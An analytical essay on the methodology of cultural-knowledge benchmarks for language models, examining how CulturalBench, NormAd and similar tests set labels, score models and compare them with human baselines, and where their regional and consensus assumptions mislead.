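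The opposing model at least does not determine which answer is correct. *MSQA* (2026), a newer benchmark of questions written by native speakers, follows the same principle. It uses models' results to calibrate difficulty, while annotators and inspectors decide whether to revise or replace a question. It also requires at least one authoritative source for each answer, which lets anyone check the answer later but excludes unwritten customs.

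### How strict a vote of four out of five is

Suppose that a share p of a region's population would choose the same answer to a question, and that the five checkers are a random sample of that population. The question passes if all five choose the answer or if exactly four do:

P(pass) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

For p = 0.7, this is 0.168 + 0.360, or about 53%. The table also shows what would happen if the researchers kept the 80% threshold but asked 20 people.

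| People who would choose the answer | Passes with 4 of 5 | Passes with 16 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 34% | 5% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% |

The vote of five usually removes answers that few people accept, and it seldom removes answers that nearly everyone accepts. It is much less reliable for answers between these extremes. An answer that half the population would reject has nearly a one in five chance of becoming a gold label. Even a unanimous vote is compatible with only about half of the population agreeing, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%.

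The share of weakly supported answers in the benchmark depends on the questions that people submit. If support for the submitted answers were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a third of the questions would pass, and 27% of those would have answers supported by less than 70% of the population. About 56% of the screened questions actually passed, so support was probably higher than an even spread would give, and the share of weakly supported answers is probably below 27%.

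The pass rate doesn't show whether the gold labels reflect a strong consensus, though. It would be about 56% if every answer had the support of 72% of people, in which case no gold label would reflect a strong consensus. It would also be about 56% if slightly more than half of the answers had 95% support and the rest had 30%, and then nearly all of the gold labels would reflect one.

Research on other kinds of human judgment also suggests that five people may be too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how many raters each item needs for a reliable comparison between models. When the calculation accounted for the same rater judging many items, the best number rose from 9 to 20 for a dataset on toxic language and from 40 to 100 for another dataset, DICES. These figures don't transfer directly to CulturalBench, because people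 probably disagree more about whether a comment is toxic than about what a tissue packet means.

Asking 20 people about each of 3,000 questions would require 60,000 answers instead of 15,000. A compromise that needs fewer answers would be to ask more people only when the first vote is four to one, since those questions are the most doubtful of the ones that pass.

### Checkers who resemble one another

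The calculation assumes that the checkers are a random sample of the country, but people who sign up to answer questions online rarely are. In a country where half the population lives in cities, a custom might be familiar to 90% of city residents but only 10% of everyone else, so half the country would know it. With five randomly chosen checkers, a question about it would pass 19% of the time. If all five lived in cities, it would pass 92% of the time, and the benchmark would present an urban custom as a national one.

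AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise benchmarks, including BLEnD, for treating a few annotators as representative of a whole group. They argue that this removes variation by class, gender, generation and religion. A stricter vote wouldn't solve this problem, because five people in their twenties might all agree on how couples plan a wedding while five of their grandparents might all agree on a different answer.

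Publishing the votes would help users judge how firm each label is. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell culturally specific norms from universal ones, does this for all 3,323 of its norms. Three people voted on each norm, and 97.44% of the votes were unanimous, though this figure covers only norms that had already passed a two-thirds vote. In a separate check, two people labelled norms from scratch, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 out of a possible 1.

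CulturalBench's public file gives the answers without the votes, so users can't tell unanimous questions from those that passed four to one. But its checking procedure is stronger than ScopeBench's in one respect, because its checkers had to answer the questions themselves. ScopeBench's voters saw a label and said whether they agreed with it, which makes it easy to go along with a mistake.

### What the vote throws away

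Human checking is especially useful after red-teaming. Phang and colleagues found that selecting examples a model gets wrong also favours examples that people disagree about. GPT-3.5 Turbo can get a question wrong because it concerns an unfamiliar custom or because it has no clear answer, and the tool doesn't show the question's writer which is the case. The vote removes many of the questions that have no clear answer.

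It also removes questions on which people have good reasons to disagree. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), people from five Arab regions rated how culturally appropriate responses were from 1 to 5. The researchers examined the 50 cases with the most disagreement, all of which had at least one rating of 1 and one of 5. In almost every case, people on both sides gave coherent reasons. They most often disagreed about whether an appropriate response should take an explicitly Arab-Islamic stance or present different views even-handedly.

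A rule requiring 80% agreement would discard such cases along with the careless mistakes. CulturalBench probably loses fewer of them, because most of its questions ask what people do rather than what they ought to do. Still, it doesn't measure how well a model handles customs that divide a society.

The check can also reject questions about customs that only some people know. If 60% of a population knows a custom and everyone else chooses "no knowledge", the question has only a 34% chance of passing, even though nobody disputes the answer. Researchers can avoid this by asking people from the relevant group, as in the second round for Wales, but only if they recognise which group that is.

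### Which customs people thought of

Neither red-teaming nor the vote would make the questions a fair sample of a culture, even if every label were correct. Writers submitted whatever customs came to mind, and the workshop instructions steered them toward differences with the question, "What makes your culture so different from US mainstream culture?" This is a good way to find customs that a model with an American bias will miss, but it gave writers less reason to mention the many habits that people in Singapore and the United States share.

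Revising questions to beat a model makes the sample less representative of everyday life. Suppose a model knows 80 out of 100 common customs in Singapore. If writers mostly keep the questions it gets wrong, most of the benchmark will be about the other 20. The model could then score 40% while knowing 80% of the customs, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the score that it is usually wrong about Singapore.

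The number of questions can also overstate how many customs the benchmark covers. Two consecutive questions about Malaysia in the public file ask how to give or receive items respectfully, and the answer to both is to use the right hand or both hands. They differ only in their wording and wrong options, so a model can get two points for one custom.

Coverage also varies by region. In the version with 1,227 questions, 211 are about five East Asian regions and 27 are about the United States and Canada combined. The 134 questions about Africa cover only Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa and Zimbabwe, so a score for "Africa" would not cover Ethiopia or Kenya.

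Chiu and colleagues reported similar limits in the workshop dataset. Most participants studied computer science, 93.5% were aged 18 to 24, and 71.7% were men. About a third of the questions concerned Chinese culture, while many other cultures had only a few. The researchers concluded that the dataset was too small and narrow to evaluate models' multicultural knowledge. CulturalBench is nearly seven times as large and has independent checkers.

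Like the workshop dataset, though, CulturalBench asks its questions in English. When the researchers asked the Chinese model Yi 34B how many tests people must pass to get a driving licence in China, it gave the wrong number in English and the right one, four, in Chinese. This was a single question, but it shows that a wrong answer in English doesn't always mean that a model lacks the knowledge.

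## What CulturalBench scores show

CulturalBench has an Easy and a Hard version, which use the same questions but differ in format and scoring. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard. It was therefore close to the human score of 92.4% on Easy but far below it on Hard.

### One question scored both ways

CulturalBench includes a question about which of four things is "an unusual common public practice" in the Netherlands. The wording is muddled, but the accepted answer is tipping generously.

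In Easy, the model sees all four options and must reply with one letter, so random guessing scores 25%. In Hard, it sees the question with one option at a time and must say whether that answer is true or false. It gets a point only if all four replies are right. The table shows how an imaginary model could pass one version and fail the other.

| Option | Accepted reply in Hard | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
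| Cycling everywhere | False | False |
| Using deodorant | False | False |
| Tipping generously | True | True |
| Talking loudly on the phone | False | True |

If this model rates generous tipping as the most unusual of the four options, it gets the point in Easy but no point in Hard, even though three of its four answers there are correct.

Chiu and colleagues give a chance score of 6.25% for CulturalBench-Hard, which assumes that a model guesses "true" or "false" with equal probability for each option. A model that guessed "true" a quarter of the time would score 10.5% on questions with one right answer (0.25 × 0.75³).

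### How much of the drop is arithmetic

To get a Hard question right, a model must judge all four statements correctly, which is harder than getting one answer right. If o1's errors on the four statements were independent, its Hard score of 61.4% would correspond to judging 88.5% of single statements correctly (0.885⁴ = 0.614). That is almost the same as its Easy score, so the 28-point drop doesn't mean that o1 lacks knowledge about an additional 28% of the questions.

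The errors probably aren't independent, though. o1 failed 38.6% of the questions in Hard. If it made one mistake on each of these, it judged 90.4% of individual statements correctly. If it made two mistakes on each, by rejecting the right answer and accepting a wrong one, it judged 80.7% correctly.

Arithmetic also can't fully explain the gap between the two scores. A model that accepted the right answer and rejected the other three on 89.6% of the questions would score 89.6% in both versions. On many questions, o1 must have picked the right option in the Easy version but accepted a second one in the Hard version, or rejected all four.

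Some models are much more prone to this than others. Averaging the regional scores in the October 2024 version of the paper gives these results:

| Model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 30.7% |
| Mistral Large | 87.4% | 46.9% |
| Mistral Large, February 2024 release | 56.7% | 50.5% |

The two Llama models score within two points of each other on Easy but 26 points apart on Hard. The gap on Hard more likely reflects Llama 3 answering either "true" or "false" too often than a large difference in cultural knowledge, since the models do about equally well at choosing between options. A strong bias toward either answer sharply lowers the Hard score because a model must judge all four options correctly to get a question right.

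The February release of Mistral Large has the opposite pattern, with a very low Easy score and a better Hard score than the other Mistral Large. The scoring rules may be responsible. Chiu and colleagues cut off each reply after two tokens and counted it as wrong unless it contained only the right label. A model that began its reply with "The answer is" would have lost the point even if it knew the custom. Format errors lower Hard scores more because each Hard question requires four correct replies. A model that broke the format 5% of the time would fail 18.5% of the questions for that reason alone.

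*CultureForest* (2026), a newer benchmark with 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, has a level that uses the same all-four rule. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, picked the right option 80.4% of the time but judged all four options correctly on only 0.5% of the questions. Tossing a coin for each option would get all four right about 6% of the time, so ignorance alone can't explain the low score.

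### Choosing an answer without reading the question

The main argument for CulturalBench-Hard is that a shortcut scores 40.4% on the multiple-choice version without using the question. Chiu and colleagues used an OpenAI model to convert the country's name and each of the four options into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with related meanings have similar embeddings, so the researchers chose the option whose embedding was most similar to that of the country's name.

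The method probably beats guessing because right answers tend to be things people mention together with the country. A procedure that links "Vietnam" more strongly to "monetary gifts" than to "educational materials" would answer a question about Lunar New Year correctly without detecting that the question was about a holiday.

Still, the shortcut can explain only a small part of o1's Easy score. Suppose o1 used it on every question it couldn't otherwise answer correctly, and the shortcut worked 40.4% of the time on those too. To reach 89.6%, o1 would still have to answer about 83% of the questions correctly without the shortcut. The test also shows only that the options make the shortcut possible, not that language models use it.

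Chiu and colleagues argue that such shortcuts are difficult to apply in CulturalBench-Hard, where the model can't compare the options. This is reasonable, but their 2024 paper doesn't test it by running the embedding method on the true-or-false statements with a cut-off for "true".

### Statements that are unclear on their own

Hiding the other options can also remove information that an honest and knowledgeable person needs. One question asks how people in Indonesia mostly spend their time on the road, with the options bicycles, motorcycles, cars and scooters. If "motorcycles" is the accepted answer, "scooters" has to be false. But many Indonesian motorcycles are scooters, and "mostly" is hard to judge without knowing the alternatives. A person who saw only "scooters" could sensibly answer "true", even if they would have understood from all four options that the question's writer wanted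 the broader word.

A question about how South Africans relax has a similar problem. Its options include "Going for a braai" and "Hosting a backyard barbecue", and a braai is a South African barbecue. In Easy, a model that knows the local word will choose it. In Hard, the same model has to mark "Hosting a backyard barbecue" as false, although the two options describe nearly the same activity.

A few options make no sense by themselves. For example, a question about alternatives to military service in South Korea has "None of the options" as its last choice. In CulturalBench-Hard, the model would have to say whether that answer is true without seeing the other options.

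The labels are also less certain in Hard. Checkers could tick more than one option, and an option counts as true if at least four of the five checkers ticked it. An option that three ticked therefore counts as false, even though most checkers accepted it, and a model that agrees with those three fails the question. The cutoff hardly matters in Easy, where the model only has to find the best-supported answer.

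*CultureForest* interprets the drop differently, concluding that models are better at "relative discrimination" (picking the best of several options) than at "absolute discrimination" (judging one option alone). This may well be true, but the same drop would appear if many statements were unclear on their own. Showing a model all four options and then asking it to judge each one could separate the two explanations. If o1 did much better, its problem in Hard would be missing context rather than missing knowledge.

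### Questions with more than one right answer

Of the 1,696 questions in the 2025 version, 142 have more than one accepted answer. Models averaged 20.9% on these questions in Hard, compared with 49.6% on the 1,554 questions with only one accepted answer. A question about the utensils that Chinese people usually use, for example, might have both chopsticks and spoons as accepted answers, and a model that accepts only chopsticks gets no credit.

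Chiu and colleagues attribute the gap to a tendency to settle on a single answer, but some of it is probably arithmetic again. A model that accepts 70% of right options and rejects 90% of wrong ones, without favouring single answers, would score 51% on questions with one right option (0.7 × 0.9³) and 40% on questions with two (0.7² × 0.9²). That gap is 11 points, and the actual gap is nearly 29.

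Another part may come from questionable labels. One question about common ways of eating in India lists four statements: using chopsticks, using a fork and knife, using hands, and eating "with a spoon only". In Easy, the model chooses among four combinations of these statements, all of which include the spoon. It can therefore find the answer using only the facts that Indians commonly eat with their hands and not with chopsticks. In Hard, it has to accept "Eating with a spoon only" as a common practice, which many people who know India well would hesitate to do.

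The gap is much too large to be sampling error, but these examples make it uncertain how much of it reflects what models believe. Chiu and colleagues found a gap of only 2.2 points for people in the 2024 version. This would be good evidence that the questions are fair if it were clear how they scored people.

### Where the human score comes from

The 2024 paper gives a human score of 92.4% on Easy and 92.6% on Hard, but it doesn't explain how the researchers calculated either figure or describe a separate group of people who took the finished test. The scores most likely come from the votes of the five checkers, who also determined the accepted answers.

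If so, the score is too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of the five checkers chose the accepted answer. The human score therefore could not have been below 80%, however confusing the original questions were. A score of 92.4% would mean that all five checkers chose the accepted answer on about 62% of the remaining questions, and four did on the rest.

The table shows the size of the effect if each checker gives one answer and the five are a random sample of the population.

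| People in the population who would choose the answer | Average share of checkers who chose it, on questions that passed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 93% |

For p = 0.7, the calculation is (0.168 × 100% + 0.360 × 80%) / 0.528 = 86%, where 0.168 is the chance of five matching votes and 0.360 is the chance of exactly four. Five new people from the same country would average 70% on such questions. The filter raises the average most on questions where people agree least, because it keeps the ones on which the checkers happened to agree.

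The narrow range of regional results fits this explanation. On CulturalBench-Easy, human scores ranged from 90.1% to 94.5% across the 11 regions. The filter would push any region's score into roughly this range, so the similar scores are not evidence that the questions are equally clear everywhere.

The human score for Hard is also odd because it is slightly higher than the human score for Easy, even though judging four statements correctly is at least as demanding as choosing the right option. The researchers may have counted single statements for people but required all four to be right for models. If so, a fair comparison would be 92.6% for people and roughly 88.5% for o1. Under the all-four rule, people would score about 74% if their errors were independent (0.926⁴), which would put them 12 points ahead of o1 instead of 31.

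This is a guess about an undocumented figure, but even without that guess, the claim that people are far ahead of models on CulturalBench isn't well supported. A convincing human baseline would need people who had no part in setting the labels and who answered the statements one at a time, as the models did.

### How much the regional scores can support

In the 2024 version, the average Hard score of 18 models was 58.0% for North America and 52.3% for South Asia, but 38.2% for South America, 37.6% for Eastern Europe and 33.6% for the Middle East. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect how much text from each region is in the training data. They add that companies hire many annotators in India, which could help explain South Asia's relatively high score.

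Models from a region's own companies did not do better on questions about that region. On East Asia, GPT-4o scored 61.4% and the Chinese model Qwen2 72B scored 50.7%. On Western Europe, GPT-4o scored 68.3% and the French company Mistral's largest model scored 48.9%. The 2025 version reaches the same conclusion about Mistral, and about DeepSeek on questions about China.

Broad differences like these are larger than the sampling error. GPT-4o scored 72.5% on 106 questions for South Asia and 54.2% on 127 for the Middle East. The gap is 18 points, and the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 12 points.

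Scores for single countries are much less certain. The 2024 version has 35 questions about Argentina. If a model answers 60% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 35) = 0.16

or 16 points in either direction. The model's score on a very large set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 76%. To get the margin down to 5 points, the benchmark would need about 370 questions per country. The 2025 version has 38 on average.

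Some regional scores also depend heavily on a few questions. They appear to be averages of country scores, in which a country with few questions counts as much as one with many. North America has 20 questions about the United States and seven about Canada, so one Canadian question moves the North American score by about seven points.

The 2024 abstract also highlights GPT-4o's lead in every region except Oceania, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.2% and GPT-4o scored 54.8%. The averages imply that Claude answered 17 of the 26 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 15. A two-question difference is too small to show that either model knows more about Australia and New Zealand.

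The questions also differ in subject from country to country. According to Chiu and colleagues, 15 of the 35 questions on Italy were about food, while 19 of the 58 on South Africa were about religion. A model could therefore score lower on South Africa than on Italy because it is less accurate about the country or because it is less accurate about religion than about food.

### What changed between the two versions of the paper

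The October 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper differ in more than the number of questions:

| | October 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,227 | 1,696 |
| Questions with several right answers | 86 | 142 |
| Average Hard score, one right answer | 43.4% | 49.6% |
| Average Hard score, several right answers | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| Range of Hard scores in the abstract | 21.4% to 61.5% | 28.7% to 61.5% |
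| Human score compared with Hard | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Weakest regions | South America, Eastern Europe, Middle East | North Africa, South America, Middle East |

The gap between the two kinds of question grew from 18 to 29 points, but the researchers changed both the questions and the models, so the larger gap doesn't mean models got worse at accepting several answers.

Both versions also contain small inconsistencies. The 2024 abstract names GPT-4o as the best model with 61.5%, although a later release of GPT-4o scored 62.0% in the same paper. The 2025 version states a minimum score of 28.7%, but its detailed results include 21.2% for Mixtral 8x7B. Its text also attributes DeepSeek R1's score of 61.3% on East Asia to DeepSeek V3. Its abstract describes GPT-4o as substantially ahead of other models, but o1 was within 0.1 points of the highest score. None of this affects the main results, but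 anyone quoting a score should take it from the detailed results of a named version.

### Whether the scores still separate newer models

The scores in both papers come from models of 2024 and early 2025. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for newer models on the 1,696 questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 89.2% when it reasoned before answering and 84.6% when it didn't. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 82.3%, Qwen3-32B 81.3% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B 70.9%. These are almost certainly Easy scores, since they are far above any of the Hard results.

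Easy can therefore still distinguish small models from large ones. It is less useful near the top, where DeepSeek-V3.2 and the older o1 are 0.4 points apart and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Because some accepted answers are doubtful, a perfect model might not score much higher.

The Hard version of CulturalBench leaves models more room to improve. In *C-Mining*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions written by another model about culture-specific concepts from Wikipedia. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's Hard score from 34.8% to 40.8%, and Qwen3-32B reached 47.0% after the same kind of training. Both scores are well below GPT-4o's from 2024. The training material included exercises in judging whether behaviour is appropriate, so part of Qwen2.5-7B's six-point gain may come from practice with such judgments rather than from new knowledge.

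The results from *CultureForest* are a useful guide for stronger models because it presents its questions both ways. Each question involves three local norms, and only the correct option describes behaviour that follows all three.

| Model | Multiple choice | All four judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% |
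| Qwen3.5-27B | 94.6% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% | 25.0% |

The 14 large models in the study all scored between 91% and 97% on multiple choice, which barely separates them. The all-four rule spreads their scores out much more, but several of the best are still within three points of one another. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model is nearly level with GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly ahead of its successor. These models may know about the same amount, but unclear statements could also give very different models similar scores. If the same is true of CulturalBench, its Hard version will be better at detecting weak models than at ranking strong ones.

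### English questions and published answers

Ye and colleagues found some evidence that CulturalBench's English-only format hides part of what models know. They kept the questions in English but trained models to choose which language to reason in. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 78.2% to 81.6%, but Qwen3-32B gained only 0.7 points. The models trained on their own reasoning, so they weren't given new facts directly. However, another model had selected the better answers by comparing them with the correct cultural information, so the training could also have reinforced the right answers.

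Translating the questions is a more direct test. *Multilingual CulturalBench (Translated Subset)* has 787 of the Easy questions in Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated them, so a low score in Swahili might reflect a bad translation. *Macaron* (2026) used questions that people wrote from templates for 20 cultural settings. It found that closed reasoning models did almost as well in local languages as in English, while open-weight models did significantly worse. Testing in English may therefore make little difference for the strongest models, but it can make weaker ones look more useful to local users than they are.

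Future scores will also be harder to trust because the CulturalBench questions and answers are public. Leiter and colleagues have already turned them into about 3,400 examples to train their cultural-error judge. That use is legitimate, but a developer who trained a chatbot on the same examples would raise its CulturalBench score without necessarily improving its knowledge of customs outside the benchmark.

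## Where everyday-question benchmarks mismeasure culture

A benchmark's score can be easy to misread even when its facts are accurate. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how well models adapt to different cultures, using short stories about etiquette. In one version of the test, even a well-informed person couldn't work out the expected answer for nearly a third of the stories.

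### A label that depends on a missing rule

NormAd-ETI, the set of stories, has 2,615 items from 75 countries. In each story, someone does something such as visiting a friend or giving a present. The model has to say whether the behaviour is socially acceptable, and can answer "yes", "no" or "neither". It gets one of three levels of context:

- a specific rule, such as greeting everyone present before starting a conversation
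- the name of a country and a general value, such as respect for the host's time
- the name of a country and nothing else

The expected answer is "yes" for 943 stories, "no" for 875 and "neutral" for 797. "Neutral" means that the rule is irrelevant to the story, although it sounds as if the behaviour were neither good nor bad. Rao and colleagues made the neutral items by pairing a story with a rule from a different group of countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

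In one neutral item, where the correct answer is "neither", Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story comes from the material on Austria, but the prompt sets it in Peru and pairs it with a rule about dressing neatly. A model given the rule can tell that it's irrelevant and answer "neither". A model given only the country has to judge whether Maria's behaviour is acceptable in Peru. A Peruvian would presumably have an opinion about that, but both "yes" and "no" would be marked wrong.

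In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark with seven models. The table gives the average results. Recall is the share of stories with a given label that the models answered correctly.

| Context | Accuracy | Recall, "yes" | Recall, "no" | Recall, "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 78.4% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.470 |
| Country and value | 61.2% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.141 |
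| Country only | 54.6% | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.048 |

A model that never answers "neither" can't score above 69.5%, however much it knows about etiquette in particular countries, so the falling accuracy doesn't by itself show that models know little about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65.3% when given only the country, although it judged 94% of the "yes" and "no" stories correctly.

Singh and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the neutral stories. When each label is weighted by its number of stories, the neutral ones account for about 54% of the drop between the first and last rows. Another 37% comes from the "no" stories, in which someone breaks a local rule and the models accept the behavior once they can't see the rule. This 37% is better evidence of missing cultural knowledge, so the flaw doesn't make the whole result meaningless.

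### Testing relevance and acceptability separately

The researchers argue that a single answer combines two decisions: whether a rule applies to the behaviour (applicability) and whether the behaviour follows it (conformity). They wrote a separate two-option question for each and scored the answers with Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of neutral stories for which the model answers that the rule doesn't apply, and specificity is the share of other stories for which it answers that the rule does. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing about 0. Average applicability fell from 0.629 when models were given the rule to 0.045 when they were given only the country, while conformity fell from 0.876 to 0.534.

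The applicability score of 0.045 results more from the flaw than from a failure of the models. When given only the country, the models had to decide whether Peru's norms have any bearing on what Maria did. They surely do, since Peru has norms about visiting people, but the answer labeled correct is that they don't. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered that the country's norms applied to about 77% and 83% of the neutral stories, respectively, which seems more sensible.

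Asking separate questions also works only if the model can make the two decisions independently. The rule applies equally to "yes" and "no" stories, so a model should answer "doesn't apply" equally often for both. When given the rule, the two frontier models did so to within one percentage point. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters answered "doesn't apply" 37.8 points more often, on average, when the character had broken the rule. Their applicability scores therefore partly reflect whether they judged the behaviour acceptable.

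Size alone doesn't explain this difference. The gap was 11.4 points for Qwen3.5-4B but 55.1 for the larger Mistral-7B. Asking a small Gemma model to write a short reason before answering reduced its gap from 56.0 points to 15.2, so the small models' gaps may come partly from answering without working through the question. The study included only two frontier models, so it's hard to say more about the cause.

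Singh and colleagues also tried to fix the original question by explaining that "neither" means the rule doesn't apply. Neutral recall rose by 0.333 when the models could see the rule but only by 0.119 when they had just the country, because rewording the question can't supply a rule that the prompt leaves out. The explanation also made the models answer "neither" too often, which lowered their accuracy on the other stories by 13.0 points with the rule and 6.1 points with just the country.

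### Six limitations of culture benchmarks

The neutral label is peculiar to NormAd, but other simplifications recur across the field. AlKhamissi and colleagues, who sorted benchmarks by how they frame culture, also describe six limitations of their design:

- Online platform bias: Social Chemistry 101, a collection of social norms, takes its situations from Reddit. It therefore reflects what a mostly Western, male and urban group of users chooses to discuss.
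- Countries treated as cultures: CultureAtlas contains statements that begin "In Chinese culture", as if one description fitted everyone in China. SeaExam is coarser still and puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label.
- Annotators treated as representatives: LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, gives little information about its annotators' backgrounds, although it treats them as representing whole groups.
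- Morals reduced to scales: MoralBench scores moral judgments using a theory that psychologists developed largely from Western, educated samples.
- Assumed consensus: NormAd treats its labels as what a country agrees on. One story has Alice arriving ten minutes late in the United Kingdom, and the expected answer is that this is unacceptable. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it at all three levels of context, and plenty of British people might too.
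- Missing context: BBQ, a test of social bias, asks about stereotypes without any of the history behind them.

AlKhamissi and colleagues' table marks all but one of the benchmarks for platform bias and only four for missing context, but these counts depend on debatable judgments. The table doesn't mark NormAd for treating countries as cultures, although a third of NormAd's prompts identify the culture only by a country's name. It also doesn't mark BBQ for missing context, although the paper's text uses BBQ as an example of that problem. The list of problems is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a benchmark than for measuring how common the problems are in the field.

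The objection to assuming consensus is also weaker for customs than for morals. A model that can't explain that a packet of tissues on a Singaporean food-court table reserves the seat lacks basic local knowledge, whatever else Singaporeans disagree about. Questions with strong agreement can therefore test for basic local knowledge, although passing them doesn't prove that a model can describe people's disagreements accurately.

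### Differences within India

A single national answer leaves out more when people in different parts of a country differ more. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in India. They asked five people from each of five regions the same 611 questions about everyday life and accepted a regional answer if at least four of a region's five participants agreed.

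All five regions had an agreed answer to 132 of the 515 questions in the final dataset, and the answers were the same on 52 of these (39.4%). The regions differed on the others, such as when shops most often offer discounts. People in the north, west and centre named the festival of Diwali, those in the south named Diwali and Pongal, and those in the east named Durga Puja. The paper's abstract gives the 39.4% as if it covered all the questions, but the figure excludes the 383 for which at least one region had no agreed answer.

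The researchers also counted partly overlapping answers, such as "silk" and "silk and cotton", as different, so they found less agreement than they would have with a looser standard. For example, on the most common gift for new parents, the north's answer was jewellery and the south's was bangles, which are a kind of jewellery.

Chance could also explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. If 70% of people in every region preferred one answer and 30% another, two regions that each reached four votes out of five would disagree about 10% of the time. In the study, pairs of regions disagreed on 32% to 40% of the questions that both had answered. A benchmark with five Indian annotators from one region would therefore probably present some regional habits as national ones.

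Models also default to some regions of India more than others. On 79 multiple-choice questions that didn't name a region, eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose central Indian answers 25% to 29% of the time and northern ones 22% to 26%. They chose western and eastern answers between 13% and 19% of the time each. Madhusudan and colleagues call this a bias because an even split would give each region about 20%. But the regions don't have equal populations, so a model that tried to give the answer most Indians would give might lean the same way.

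When the question named the region, only 13% to 21% of the models' short answers were fully correct. The models did better than this suggests, since only 11% to 18% of the answers were wrong. The rest were partly correct, and in a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude, 89 simply added too much.

### One language in five places

Grouping people by language can hide cultural differences as easily as grouping them by nationality. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about Chinese expressions used in five places. In a coffee shop in Singapore or Malaysia, for example, the words for "kick a ball" can mean Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A model that takes them literally may reply that it's naughty to play football indoors.

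| Place | Average of 11 models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

Different people wrote the questions for each place, so some sets could be harder than others. But a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the 29-point gap between Taiwan and Singapore, because people scored only about four points lower on the Singaporean questions.

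Averages across models exaggerate the problem for users of the best models. Hong Kong's average is low partly because three models scored 10% or less on its mostly Cantonese questions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored within a point of people. But for Singapore, even the best model, GPT-5.1, scored 22 points below people.

RegioZH tests regional wording more than customs. A model could know what Singaporeans drink for breakfast and still fail because it doesn't know the slang. Zheng and colleagues found that giving the model an expert role in the prompt raised scores for 20 of 25 combinations of model and place, typically by a few points, so some of the errors aren't due to missing knowledge. Still, a single score for "Chinese" would be a poor guide for someone choosing a model for Singapore.

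### Why researchers still use countries

Country scores still have some use. Surveys, official statistics and recruitment platforms mostly sort people by country, so researchers can get data at that level. Laws, currencies and public holidays are also largely national. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that nationality remains useful as one layer among several.

Country data can also support tests of more than isolated facts. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes a study of eight models and 170 countries. The study measured how well the models reproduced the pattern of similarities and differences between countries in nine areas, including food, religion and holidays. For example, some countries' national dishes share ingredients and cooking styles. Newer models trained to follow instructions matched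 the real patterns better than older ones, but larger models weren't reliably better. This approach can't detect differences within a country.

### Facts about a culture and talk about it

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) reviewed 57 papers for the limitations that researchers acknowledged in their own work. In 40% of the papers, researchers said they had covered too few cultures, in 28% that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within groups, and in 12% that a fixed dataset can't follow a changing culture. Zhou et al. argue that more detailed categories wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that the field lacks a theory of culture.

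One argument about benchmarks built from web text relies on a distinction from linguistics. Americans from the Midwest tend to say "pop" where others say "soda", so the word is a sign of where a speaker comes from. The belief that Midwesterners say "pop" is a separate piece of culture, and it belongs to whoever expresses it. A program that searches the web for statements about the Midwest collects this belief, but doesn't observe how Midwesterners speak.

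Zhou and colleagues conclude that such programs can only learn stereotypes. They use the word in a technical sense, for associations that people comment on, so a stereotype may be true. But it can also persist after the facts have changed. For example, people describe "authentic" residents of Pittsburgh in terms that recall its industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

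The argument is convincing for collections such as CultureBank, which comes from social media. It applies less to BLEnD, whose annotators describe places where they have lived for most of their lives. But an annotator who names a common snack for preschool children in their country reports a belief about other people's families. Asking parents what their own child ate yesterday would measure the habit more directly, but would take many more respondents.

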